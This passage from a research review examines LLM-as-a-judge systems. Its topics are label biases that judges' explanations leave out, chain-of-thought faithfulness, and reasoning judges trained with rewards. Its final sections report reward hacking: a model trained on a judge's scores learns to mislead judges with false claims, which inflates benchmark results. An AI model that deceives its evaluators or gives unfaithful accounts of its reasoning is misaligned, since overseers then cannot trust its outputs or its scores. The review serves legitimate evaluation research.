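| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

All 17 differences are in the same direction, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But each of the seven differences of five points or less is weak evidence on its own. Even if only five verdicts changed and all five followed the label, five coin tosses would all land the same way about 6% of the time. The only evidence for a preference for a language model over an unknown source comes from differences this small.

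None of the roughly 3,400 explanations mentioned a label. The judges cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

The prompt is part of the reason the explanations omit these influences. It told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, then asked for a brief explanation of "why this response is better". An expert's name on an answer doesn't make the answer clearer, so a judge that followed the instructions would have little reason to mention it. A prompt that asked what had influenced the verdict might produce different explanations. The reply format also put the verdict before the reason, so GPT-4o chose an answer first and justified it afterwards, although the paper describes the justifications as chain-of-thought reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Flash may have reasoned privately before giving its verdict and explanation.

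### Labels that some judges did mention

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. They kept the same two datasets and prompt. The GPT-4o figures for source and date match those in *The Silent Judge* in eight of nine comparisons, so they probably come largely from the same runs and don't count as a replication.

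On LitBench, some judges followed the labels on most pairs. Each cell below shows the net shift in percentage points, then the percentage of explanations that mention the label.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 8 / 1.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 / 1 | 7 / 0 | 19 / 3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 / 0 | 45 / 1.5 | 35 / 6.5 |
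| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5 | 25 / 0 | 74 / 13 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 65 / 1.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 46 / 5.5 |

A net shift of 71 points means that Claude-3-Haiku's verdict depended on the date for at least 71 of the 100 pairs, but none of its explanations mentioned the date.

Despite the paper's title, two of the six judges often mentioned labels when they judged the factual answers in ELI5. Qwen3-235B mentioned education in 76% of its explanations, the date in 57% and ethnicity in 46%. Gemma-3-27B mentioned them in 58%, 46% and 25%, respectively. The other four judges never mentioned the date or ethnicity on ELI5 and mentioned education in at most 7% of explanations.

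The judges that mentioned the date were no less biased than the one that didn't. Gemma's verdicts shifted by 37 points and Qwen's by 32, compared with 30 for GPT-4o, which never mentioned it. But a reader of Gemma's or Qwen's explanations could at least have noticed the bias. The date may even be relevant to a factual question, since an answer from 1950 could be out of date, and then there would be good reason to include it in the explanation.

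A mention doesn't prove that the label mattered, either. Ethnicity came up in nearly half of Qwen's ELI5 explanations, but Qwen's verdicts shifted by only 3 points. The explanations may have mentioned the label only to dismiss it, or ethnicity may have swayed different verdicts in opposite directions. To tell these cases apart, one would count mentions only on pairs where the verdict changed with the label, and check how each explanation uses the label. Gender produced no large shifts, and none of the explanations mentioned it.

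Averaged over all judges and labels, the labels shifted verdicts more for stories than for factual answers (23 points against 18), but explanations mentioned the labels less often (2% against 10%). When two stories are about equally good, a judge has little besides the label to base its verdict on, and it can always find something to praise in the story it picks.

### Gathering evidence before choosing

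A judge might better resist labels about who or what wrote a text if it had to write down its evidence before stating a preference. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* by having five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) compare summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. The prompt labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older extractive program, which copies sentences from the document.

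There were five conditions:

- Blind: the judge sees no labels.
- Truth: it sees the correct labels.
- Flip: it sees the labels reversed.
- Placebo: it sees badges that look credible but carry no information.
- Reveal-After: it judges with reversed labels, then sees the correct ones and may revise its verdict.

The "correct" labels for the paraphrased pairs are also made up, because a language model wrote both texts. Truth and Flip therefore just point the judge towards different summaries.

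Tapwal and colleagues compared three procedures. The plain judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. The second procedure added four criteria to the prompt: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations. It could not edit these notes afterwards, and had to base its scores and verdict on them. The researchers also padded one summary with redundant text, or gave it a more confident tone. The table shows the range across the five judges.

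| Measure | Plain | Criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts revised in Reveal-After | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift towards the confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |

Gathering evidence first reduced every effect in the table. But much of the drop in revisions may come from ties, since a judge that called every pair a tie would never revise a verdict. Ties are correct for these pairs, so this is an improvement, but it doesn't show how the procedure handles labels when one summary is better. The rules also prevent the judge from changing its notes after the reveal, so it has little room to change its verdict. Asking the plain judge to decide again with no new labels would show how many of its revisions come from being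 asked twice.

The criteria alone left revisions almost unchanged and made judges more vulnerable to padding and confidence than the plain prompt did. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency lead judges to over-reward an assertive tone. They describe the procedure as reasoning before the verdict, but in their printed prompt the verdict comes first, followed by two to four sentences of explanation. The result may therefore be due more to the wording of the criteria than to any reasoning.

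The main measure of label influence is harder to interpret. It takes all the movement in verdicts relative to the Blind condition and gives the share that goes towards the favoured summary:

share = shift to favoured summary / (shift to favoured summary + shift to other summary + shift to ties)

Only increases count as shifts. If the plain judge never calls a tie, the share is 1.00 whether its verdicts for the favoured summary rise from 50% to 51% or from 50% to 100%. All five plain judges scored 1.00 with correct labels and about 0 with reversed ones. A judge that followed the labels should score high both times, whereas one that moved towards the same summary whichever labels it saw would produce the pattern that the paper reports.

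The explanations changed even when the verdict stayed the same. For the label conditions, the paper reports an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations of the same verdict, on a scale where 0 is identical and 0.5 is unrelated. Distances that large would mean the explanations were closer to opposites than to unrelated texts, so the figure is probably something else, perhaps the share of explanations that changed noticeably. With padding or a confident tone, the distances were more believable, at 0.08 to 0.28, and evidence-first explanations changed least.

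A judge that resists cues may still judge worse. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, a similar rule lowered agreement with human preferences.

### Whether silence proves unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their view, an explanation compresses a complicated computation into a few sentences, so it may omit one influence and still describe others correctly.

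Their evidence comes from models that answered multiple-choice questions after writing out their reasoning. The researchers hinted at an answer other than the one the model had originally given, for example by adding that a Stanford professor favoured it, stating it in the metadata, or marking it with black squares. When a hint changed the answer, the three smaller models they tested left the hint out of their reasoning at least 80% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava then used several other methods to examine the explanations that didn't mention the hint.

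In one test, researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the silent explanations in many settings, and for up to 60% in the highest case. In another test, they trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps, then checked whether its answer changed when it responded without the written reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

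They also sampled many explanations per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, the chance was close to 0.9 with 16 explanations. If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, but a user who reads only one explanation will see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For the metadata and black-square hints, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention for the smaller models.

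The strongest evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, given a prompt x and written reasoning c. Write x′ for the prompt with the hint, and c′ for reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that doesn't mention it. Then

direct effect = average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

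The indirect effect measures how much replacing the original reasoning with c′ changes the probability of the hinted answer once the hint is removed from the prompt. For example, if that probability is 0.20 with the original reasoning and 0.45 with c′, the indirect effect is 0.25. For the professor hint, the effect was clearly above zero in all three smaller models on all three sets of questions. Reasoning that never mentioned the professor still made the professor's answer more likely, so it influenced the answer and wasn't only a justification written after the decision.

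Suppose a judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, and an "Expert" label on Answer A shapes the explanation without being mentioned in it. An experimenter could remove the labels, give the judge the same explanation, and check whether it still leans towards A. If it does, the explanation contributed to the verdict even though it left out the label.

In both cue-swap papers by Marioriyad and colleagues, the judge gave its verdict before its explanation. Unless the judge reasoned privately first, the label could not have affected the verdict through the explanation, so the indirect effect is zero by design. The prompt asked for a brief explanation, which can't list every influence. But brevity doesn't easily account for why no explanation mentioned a label that decided 71 verdicts in 100.

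The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Zaman and Srivastava call an explanation faithful if it matches the reasoning that produced the answer, even if it leaves something out. This report's definition is stricter and requires a faithful explanation to name what caused the verdict. An auditor looking for bias needs the stricter definition, because an explanation that correctly describes three minor influences but omits the label won't reveal the bias.

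### Asking the model directly

One way to look for influences that an explanation leaves out is to ask the judge why it chose an answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on a task other than judging. They asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into each model's private reasoning that told it to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. DeepSeek-R1 included the obvious choice in 99.7% of its original lists. That fell to 26.4% when the inserted reason for leaving it out was extreme, such as hatred of humans, and to 43.6% when the reason was plausible.

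The researchers then asked each model why the item was missing. DeepSeek-R1 gave the inserted reason in 5.1% of replies when that reason was extreme and in 35.3% when it was plausible. The corresponding rates were 17.9% and 70.9% for Qwen3-235B, and 1.0% and 14.2% for Qwen3-8B. The other replies often gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields.

The model did not write the inserted text, so these rates may not apply to labels in a judge's prompt. Still, they suggest that asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute for an experiment, especially when the real reason would look bad.

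### Building the explanation from outside the judge

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents CLoVE, a method that doesn't rely on the judge's own account of its verdicts. In the paper's main example, a judge that screens prompts for harm wrongly flags the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?"

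A separate language model first proposes reasons for each possible verdict, "harmful" or "harmless". LIME, a standard method for finding influential words, then varies the words of the input and measures how the judge's verdict changes. Here, "cut off" pushes the verdict towards "harmful", while "fish" and "cooking" push it towards "harmless". Another language model then keeps only the proposed reasons that these words support. The resulting explanation is that the judge found the prompt harmful *because* of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, *despite* the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

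Only the LIME step tests the judge. In the last step, a model checks whether a reason fits some words, which is weaker than showing that the reason caused the verdict. For example, "cut off" may well suggest distressing imagery even if the imagery didn't affect the verdict. A more direct test would be to rewrite the prompt without the imagery and run the judge again.

CLoVE could in principle expose the influence of a label such as "Expert", since LIME would find that the word affects the verdict. But CLoVE's last step only removes reasons, so if the first model doesn't propose the author's status as a reason, the explanation will omit the label's influence. The influence of position is even harder to expose, because no single word in the input represents it.

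A second algorithm, GloVE, merges many of these explanations into general rules for predicting the judge's verdicts. Across seven datasets, the rules matched 71% to 98% of the verdicts of one safety judge, Granite Guardian, and 57% to 97% of those of another, LlamaGuard. Some of the highest figures come from datasets that consist mostly of harmful prompts, where always predicting "harmful" would also do well. The rules didn't help people much in a study with 18 participants. Those who saw them predicted the judge's verdict correctly 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw rules from an older method.

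### Whether explaining changes the bias itself

No study seems to have measured a cue's effect on the same judge both when it explains its verdict and when it gives only a verdict. Tapwal and colleagues compared three procedures, but all three included an explanation. The cue-swap results therefore show that explanations can hide a bias, but not that they cause or remove it.

The closest experiment, in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, varied private reasoning. It added misleading or irrelevant sentences to 1,000 RewardBench comparisons and ran Qwen3-4B with thinking off and on. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed.

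| Sentence added | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people prefer one answer | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| An assistant belongs to a demographic group | 12.2 | 6.8 |
| An assistant is Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| An assistant volunteers at an animal shelter, or a similar detail | 10.8 | 6.2 |

The paper concludes that thinking makes judges more robust to bias. But the animal-shelter sentence changed almost as many verdicts as the others, and more than the author's identity did when thinking was off. Its effect roughly estimates how many verdicts would change if the judge were simply rerun, although praise for an assistant's volunteering might also sway a judge. Subtracting that effect leaves 2.6 points for the majority opinion without thinking and 2.0 points with it. These figures suggest that thinking made the judge's verdicts more stable in general but hardly reduced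 the specific effect of the majority opinion. The experiment did not count how often the judge mentioned the added sentence.

Comparisons between reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts give mixed results. When Wang and colleagues said that the majority preferred the wrong answer, accuracy on one set of human preferences fell from 70% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 73% to 37% for its reasoning counterpart, R1. When they added a false authority to wrong answers on history questions, accuracy fell from 69% to 52% for Llama 3.3 and from 61% to 29% for R1-70b, a reasoning model based on it.

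The private reasoning sometimes showed the cue influencing the verdict. In the cases that Wang and colleagues describe, the reasoning began with the model's own assessment, mentioned that it conflicted with the majority, and gradually changed the criteria to fit. An auditor who can read the private reasoning might catch an influence that a short visible explanation omits, but a few selected cases aren't enough to establish how often that would happen.

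A direct test would run the same judge in verdict-only, verdict-first and explain-first conditions, with the same pairs, labels and number of plain reruns in each. If the labels shifted verdicts by 18 points in the first two conditions and 9 in the third, writing the explanation first would have halved the bias. If the shift were 18 points in all three, the explanation would not have changed the bias.

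## Judges trained to reason, and models trained on their verdicts

Most of the judges described so far are general-purpose models that researchers prompted to explain their verdicts. Prompting gets a model to explain, but training can change the kind of explanation it tends to write, by rewarding those that end in a correct verdict. In the tip example, the judge is right in 98% of the runs in which it calculates the tip and in 30% of those in which it discusses tone. If training raised the share of runs with a calculation from 70% to 95%, the judge's accuracy would rise from about 78% to about 95% (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.3), even if its arithmetic got no better.

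Training also improves judges that give only a verdict, so finding out what reasoning adds requires comparing a trained reasoning judge with a judge that had the same training but doesn't reason.

### Reasoning before "Yes" or "No"

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, made an early version of this comparison. They trained Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to check solutions to mathematics and word-manipulation problems. The direct version reads a problem and a solution, which together with the instructions make up x, and answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability of "Yes", p(Yes | x). The reasoning version first writes an explanation e, and its score is p(Yes | x, e). To make the score less dependent on a single explanation, the researchers sampled K of them and took the average:

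score = (1/K) Σₖ p(Yes | x, eₖ)

With K = 32, this estimates an explain-first judge's overall chance of giving a verdict, which is a sum over all possible explanations. In one of the paper's examples, a solution with an algebra error got an average score of 0.438. The judge's explanations probably led to different verdicts, so a single run could have confidently judged the solution right or wrong.

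The reasoning version also needed explanations to learn from. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote them for grade-school problems, and the researchers kept only those that ended in the correct verdict. This filter is weak because a guess passes half the time. If a model really checks 40% of solutions and guesses on the rest, it is right on 70% overall, and 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 43% of the explanations that pass the filter come from guesses. The researchers therefore showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote, which made the resulting judge considerably better, though the judge itself never saw the reference.

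They then used each judge to pick the best of several solutions that Gemini had written. With the reasoning version, the share of grade-school math problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The direct version did about as well as or slightly better than a conventional classifier, and the reasoning version did substantially better than both. In one problem, two streaming services cost $10 each before a 20% discount, and the solution gave $8 as the total for both. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning judge calculated the correct total of $16 and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

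Training mattered as well as reasoning. The small trained judges outperformed Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that was prompted to reason and had the same number of votes. The comparison between the two trained versions isn't quite equal, because the reasoning version learned from explanations based on reference solutions, while the direct version learned only from "Yes" and "No". The reasoning version also wrote up to 32 explanations per solution, although it needed only two to beat its single most probable explanation.

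### Rewarding correct verdicts

In *Generative Verifiers*, the judge imitates explanations written by another model. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead let the judge write its own explanations and rewarded it for the verdict. They also included open-ended questions, which have no checkable answer, so they constructed pairs in which one answer was known to be better. For 17,000 prompts from real chat logs, a model altered the user's instruction, and its answer to the altered version served as the worse one. For 5,000 prompts from a mathematics dataset, the worse answer was one with the wrong result.

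During training, the judge sees a pair and writes five replies, each with reasoning followed by a verdict. A reply scores 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reply's score with the group's average. If three of the five are right, the average is 0.6. The right replies score 0.4 above it and become more likely, while the wrong ones score 0.6 below it and become less likely.

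To reduce position bias, each pair of responses appears in both orders in the same training batch. In one variant, the judge earns a reward of 1 only if its verdict is correct in both orders. Rewarding agreement between the two verdicts alone would also reward a judge that was wrong both times.

The pointwise variant scores one answer at a time, from 0 to 10. In training, it gets a reward of 1 if it gives the better answer of a pair the higher score, so it can learn to score without being given correct scores. Because it scores each answer separately, the order of the answers can't change its verdict, but it can give both the same score.

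The table shows results for judges based on Llama-3.1-8B. PPE Correctness is a set of answer pairs with checkable results. "Right" means that a pairwise judge picked the better answer in both orders, or that a pointwise judge gave it the higher score. "Undecided" means that the pairwise judge's verdict changed with the order, or that the pointwise judge's scores tied.

| Judge | PPE: right | PPE: undecided | JudgeBench: right | JudgeBench: undecided |
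|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untrained | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Pairwise, reward for each right verdict | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| Pairwise, reward only if right in both orders | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| Pointwise, untrained | 42.9 | 25.1 | 46.3 | 26.9 |
| Pointwise, trained | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |

On PPE, the stricter reward made the judge more consistent but no more accurate. Its average accuracy over the two orders was 58.3%, compared with 58.8% with the simpler reward.

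The pointwise judge's lead also depends on the measure, which counts every undecided pair as wrong. If undecided pairs count as half right, the trained pointwise judge scores 53.8 + 4.7 = 58.5% on PPE, almost exactly matching the pairwise judges. On JudgeBench, its lead over the best pairwise judge shrinks from 12 points to about 3.

The July 2025 version of *J1* doesn't include a judge trained the same way that gives a verdict without reasoning. The nearest comparison is EvalPlanner, an earlier judge that learned from the same data. J1 beat it by 5.7 points on the full PPE benchmark at 8 billion parameters and by 1.7 points at 70 billion. But EvalPlanner also reasons, so the difference reflects the training method. Conventional reward models output a score and no text, but comparing them with J1 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning because their training data differ. One with 8 billion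 parameters outperformed J1 on PPE, 60.9% to 59.8%, after training on about 45 times as many pairs.

Whitehouse and colleagues report that their judges learned to set out criteria and write their own reference answers. However, the prompt includes instructions to do both, so the judges may have learned to follow it more fully rather than discovered these methods themselves.

### Which tasks gained most

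*JudgeLRM*, by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), comes closer to an equal comparison because both of its judges started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and were trained on the same pairs of answers, which GPT-4 had scored. One judge was trained to imitate GPT-4's judgements. The other reasoned first and was rewarded mainly for ranking the two answers as GPT-4 had, and less for matching the scores and following the format. On PandaLM, a test set with human labels, the imitating judge had an F1 of 68.0 and the reasoning judge had 75.1.

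The gain was largest in the categories where the most comparisons seemed to need reasoning:

| Category | Comparisons that need reasoning (%) | F1, imitating judge | F1, reasoning judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and media | 28.7 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 4.5 |
| Everyday tasks | 24.2 | 60.8 | 65.0 | 4.3 |
| Search and information | 18.5 | 58.1 | 60.4 | 2.3 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 1.7 |
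| Office work | 6.7 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 0.0 |

This neat pattern rests on only five categories, with 104 to 195 comparisons each. A language model also decided which comparisons needed reasoning, and it was sometimes wrong. In one printed example, the two answers to the equation x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0 are x = 2 and x = 0. The model rated the comparison as needing little reasoning, on the grounds that anyone could substitute the values and see that x = 2 is correct. But substituting 2 gives −20 instead of 0. The only real solution is 4, so both answers are wrong, and the human annotators had rightly called the pair a tie.

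In the one reply that the paper prints, the imitating judge gives its scores before explaining them. The two judges therefore differed both in how they learned and in whether the explanation could affect the verdict.

When the two answers swapped places, the reasoning judge kept its verdict on 84.5% of pairs, compared with 77.1% for the untrained model. Longer reasoning did not help by itself. When Chen and colleagues added a small reward for writing more than 120 tokens, F1 fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

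### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge rewarded only for its verdict doesn't have to explain it faithfully. In the tip example, the judge gets a reward of 1 for choosing Answer A, whether it calculated $7.20 or chose A because it is shorter. GRPO then makes every token of the successful reply more likely, including any sentence that didn't affect the verdict. If the better answers in the training pairs tend to be shorter, the judge can learn to choose by length while writing about accuracy, without being penalised for the mismatch.

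The reward does encourage a judge to use its explanation when the right answer isn't immediately clear, because working through the calculation then produces more correct verdicts. On easier pairs, the judge would earn the same reward whatever explanation it wrote. This may be why rewarding only the verdict made the judge's reasons worse in the earlier experiment on human reasons.

Filtering explanations by their verdict has the same weakness, even when the verdict must match a human's. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the reasoning behind human ratings, because most datasets record only the ratings. They had a reasoning model rate each item up to 16 times and kept the first line of reasoning that ended in the human rating. The items included short stories, essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot replies.

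A matching rating is weak evidence that the model reasoned as the human did. On a five-point scale, a model that picked ratings at random would match the human at least once in 16 attempts about 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't guarantee similar reasoning. They don't assess whether the reasoning is valid, only whether it is useful for training.

Training an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on the recovered reasoning improved its agreement with human ratings on most tasks. Averaged over eight tasks, agreement measured by Kendall's τ rose from 0.197 to 0.281, while training on the ratings alone left it at 0.191. The largest gain was for the complexity of short stories, from 0.177 to 0.463. But for how engaging a story was, τ fell from 0.275 to 0.048. The authors suspect that this task had too little good data. Another possibility is that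 readers' sense of engagement doesn't follow from reasons a model can reconstruct.

The ratings-only judge is a weak baseline because the underlying model had learned to reason before it answered, and training on ratings alone stopped it from doing so. Its score is therefore little evidence of how well a model built to answer directly would learn from the same ratings.

The recovered reasoning also helped judges that could not be retrained. The researchers extracted typical criticisms for each rating from this reasoning and had a model turn them into more detailed scoring guidelines. With the new guidelines, the average τ of four large judges rose from 0.316 to 0.361, and the judges agreed more with one another.

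Explanations that a model wrote after seeing the human rating worked almost as well for this purpose as reasoning that came before the rating. On three tasks, guidelines based on the explanations gave τ values of 0.330, 0.376 and 0.172, compared with 0.380, 0.370 and 0.188 for guidelines based on the reasoning. The original guidelines scored lower than both on all three tasks. An explanation can therefore help other judges even if it was written to justify a rating that was already known.

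### Training other models on a judge's verdicts

The experiments above mostly test judges on fixed sets of answers. When developers use a judge's scores as rewards, training changes the model's answers to raise those scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

One strong model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the scores treated as correct. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were trained as judges to predict those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned from the scores alone. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the strong model's private reasoning as well as its scores, and were then trained with a reward for accurate scores. Three small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, then trained for up to 1,200 steps, with the mean of the judge's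 score distribution as their reward. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored their replies to 1,000 new prompts.

With non-reasoning judges, the training judge's scores climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the strong judge's scores rose at first and then fell. This is known as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented it.

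Both sets of scores rose with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The strong judge's scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The models trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge eventually got worse.

Agreement with the strong judge on a fixed test set did not predict these outcomes. The table gives that agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

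| Training judge | Agreement | Strong judge's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitation | 85.1 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
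| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The 14B judge agreed with the strong judge more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but models trained on the 14B judge's scores did far worse than those trained on the 4B judge's. Giving the 14B judge a separate rubric for each prompt, written by the strong judge, raised its agreement above that of every reasoning judge in the table, but models trained on its scores still learned to exploit it.

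Reasoning alone didn't prevent reward hacking either. It still occurred with judges that learned to reason through rewards, without imitating the strong judge's reasoning, and with judges that imitated very short reasoning (about 43 tokens on average). Judges that imitated long reasoning, of nearly 1,000 tokens, gave the best results.

### What the high scores consisted of

Liu and colleagues found that the Llama model had learned to get high scores by misleading the judge instead of doing what the user asked. All of the more than 100 replies they inspected used this strategy. In its written reasoning, the strong judge accepted the false claims in the reply and then gave a high score that followed from them, so its explanation was coherent even though its verdict was wrong.

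Warnings in the judge's prompt did not stop the deception, even when the researchers wrote them to counter this strategy. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark by comparing replies with those of a baseline model. On the creative-writing part, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second Llama model, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, also misled GPT-4.1 and so scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

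The reasoning judges were therefore better only at predicting the strong judge's scores, including its mistaken ones. They seem to have acquired its weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so the same replies fooled both. The non-reasoning judges probably had weaknesses of their own, which the strong judge could detect. Both groups of models had learned to exploit a judge, but the strong judge's scores revealed this only in the models trained on the non-reasoning judges' verdicts.

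### Why a fixed test set is not enough

A fixed test set measures how often a judge errs on the answers that models ordinarily write, whereas training a model on the judge's verdicts pushes it toward the answers that the judge overrates most. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is bad but gets a 9, and the judge scores all the others correctly. The judge would look almost perfect on a test set like the 738 answers that Liu and colleagues used, because a set of that size would contain about one such reply on average, or none if its answers came from models that never write them.

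A model in training produces far more replies. At 1,000 replies per step, it would produce about one of the bad ones at every step. GRPO compares that reply with others to the same prompt. If the judge gives seven replies a 7 and the bad one a 9, the average is 7.25 and the standard deviation is 0.66. The bad reply's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is (9 − 7.25) / 0.66 ≈ 2.6, while each of the others gets about −0.4. The bad reply then becomes more common in later steps, where training reinforces it again. After enough steps, replies that trigger the judge's rare error may make up most of what the model writes.

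The fixed-set accuracies of *J1* and *JudgeLRM* therefore don't show how well either judge would work as a source of rewards. Testing that requires training a model against the judge and then evaluating the model's replies by some other means. A second language model may not be independent enough, since the same strategy worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and the researchers discovered it by reading the replies. The same caution applies to the earlier finding that a judge trained on human reasons produced a better chat model, because part of the evidence came from the creative-writing section of the same benchmark.
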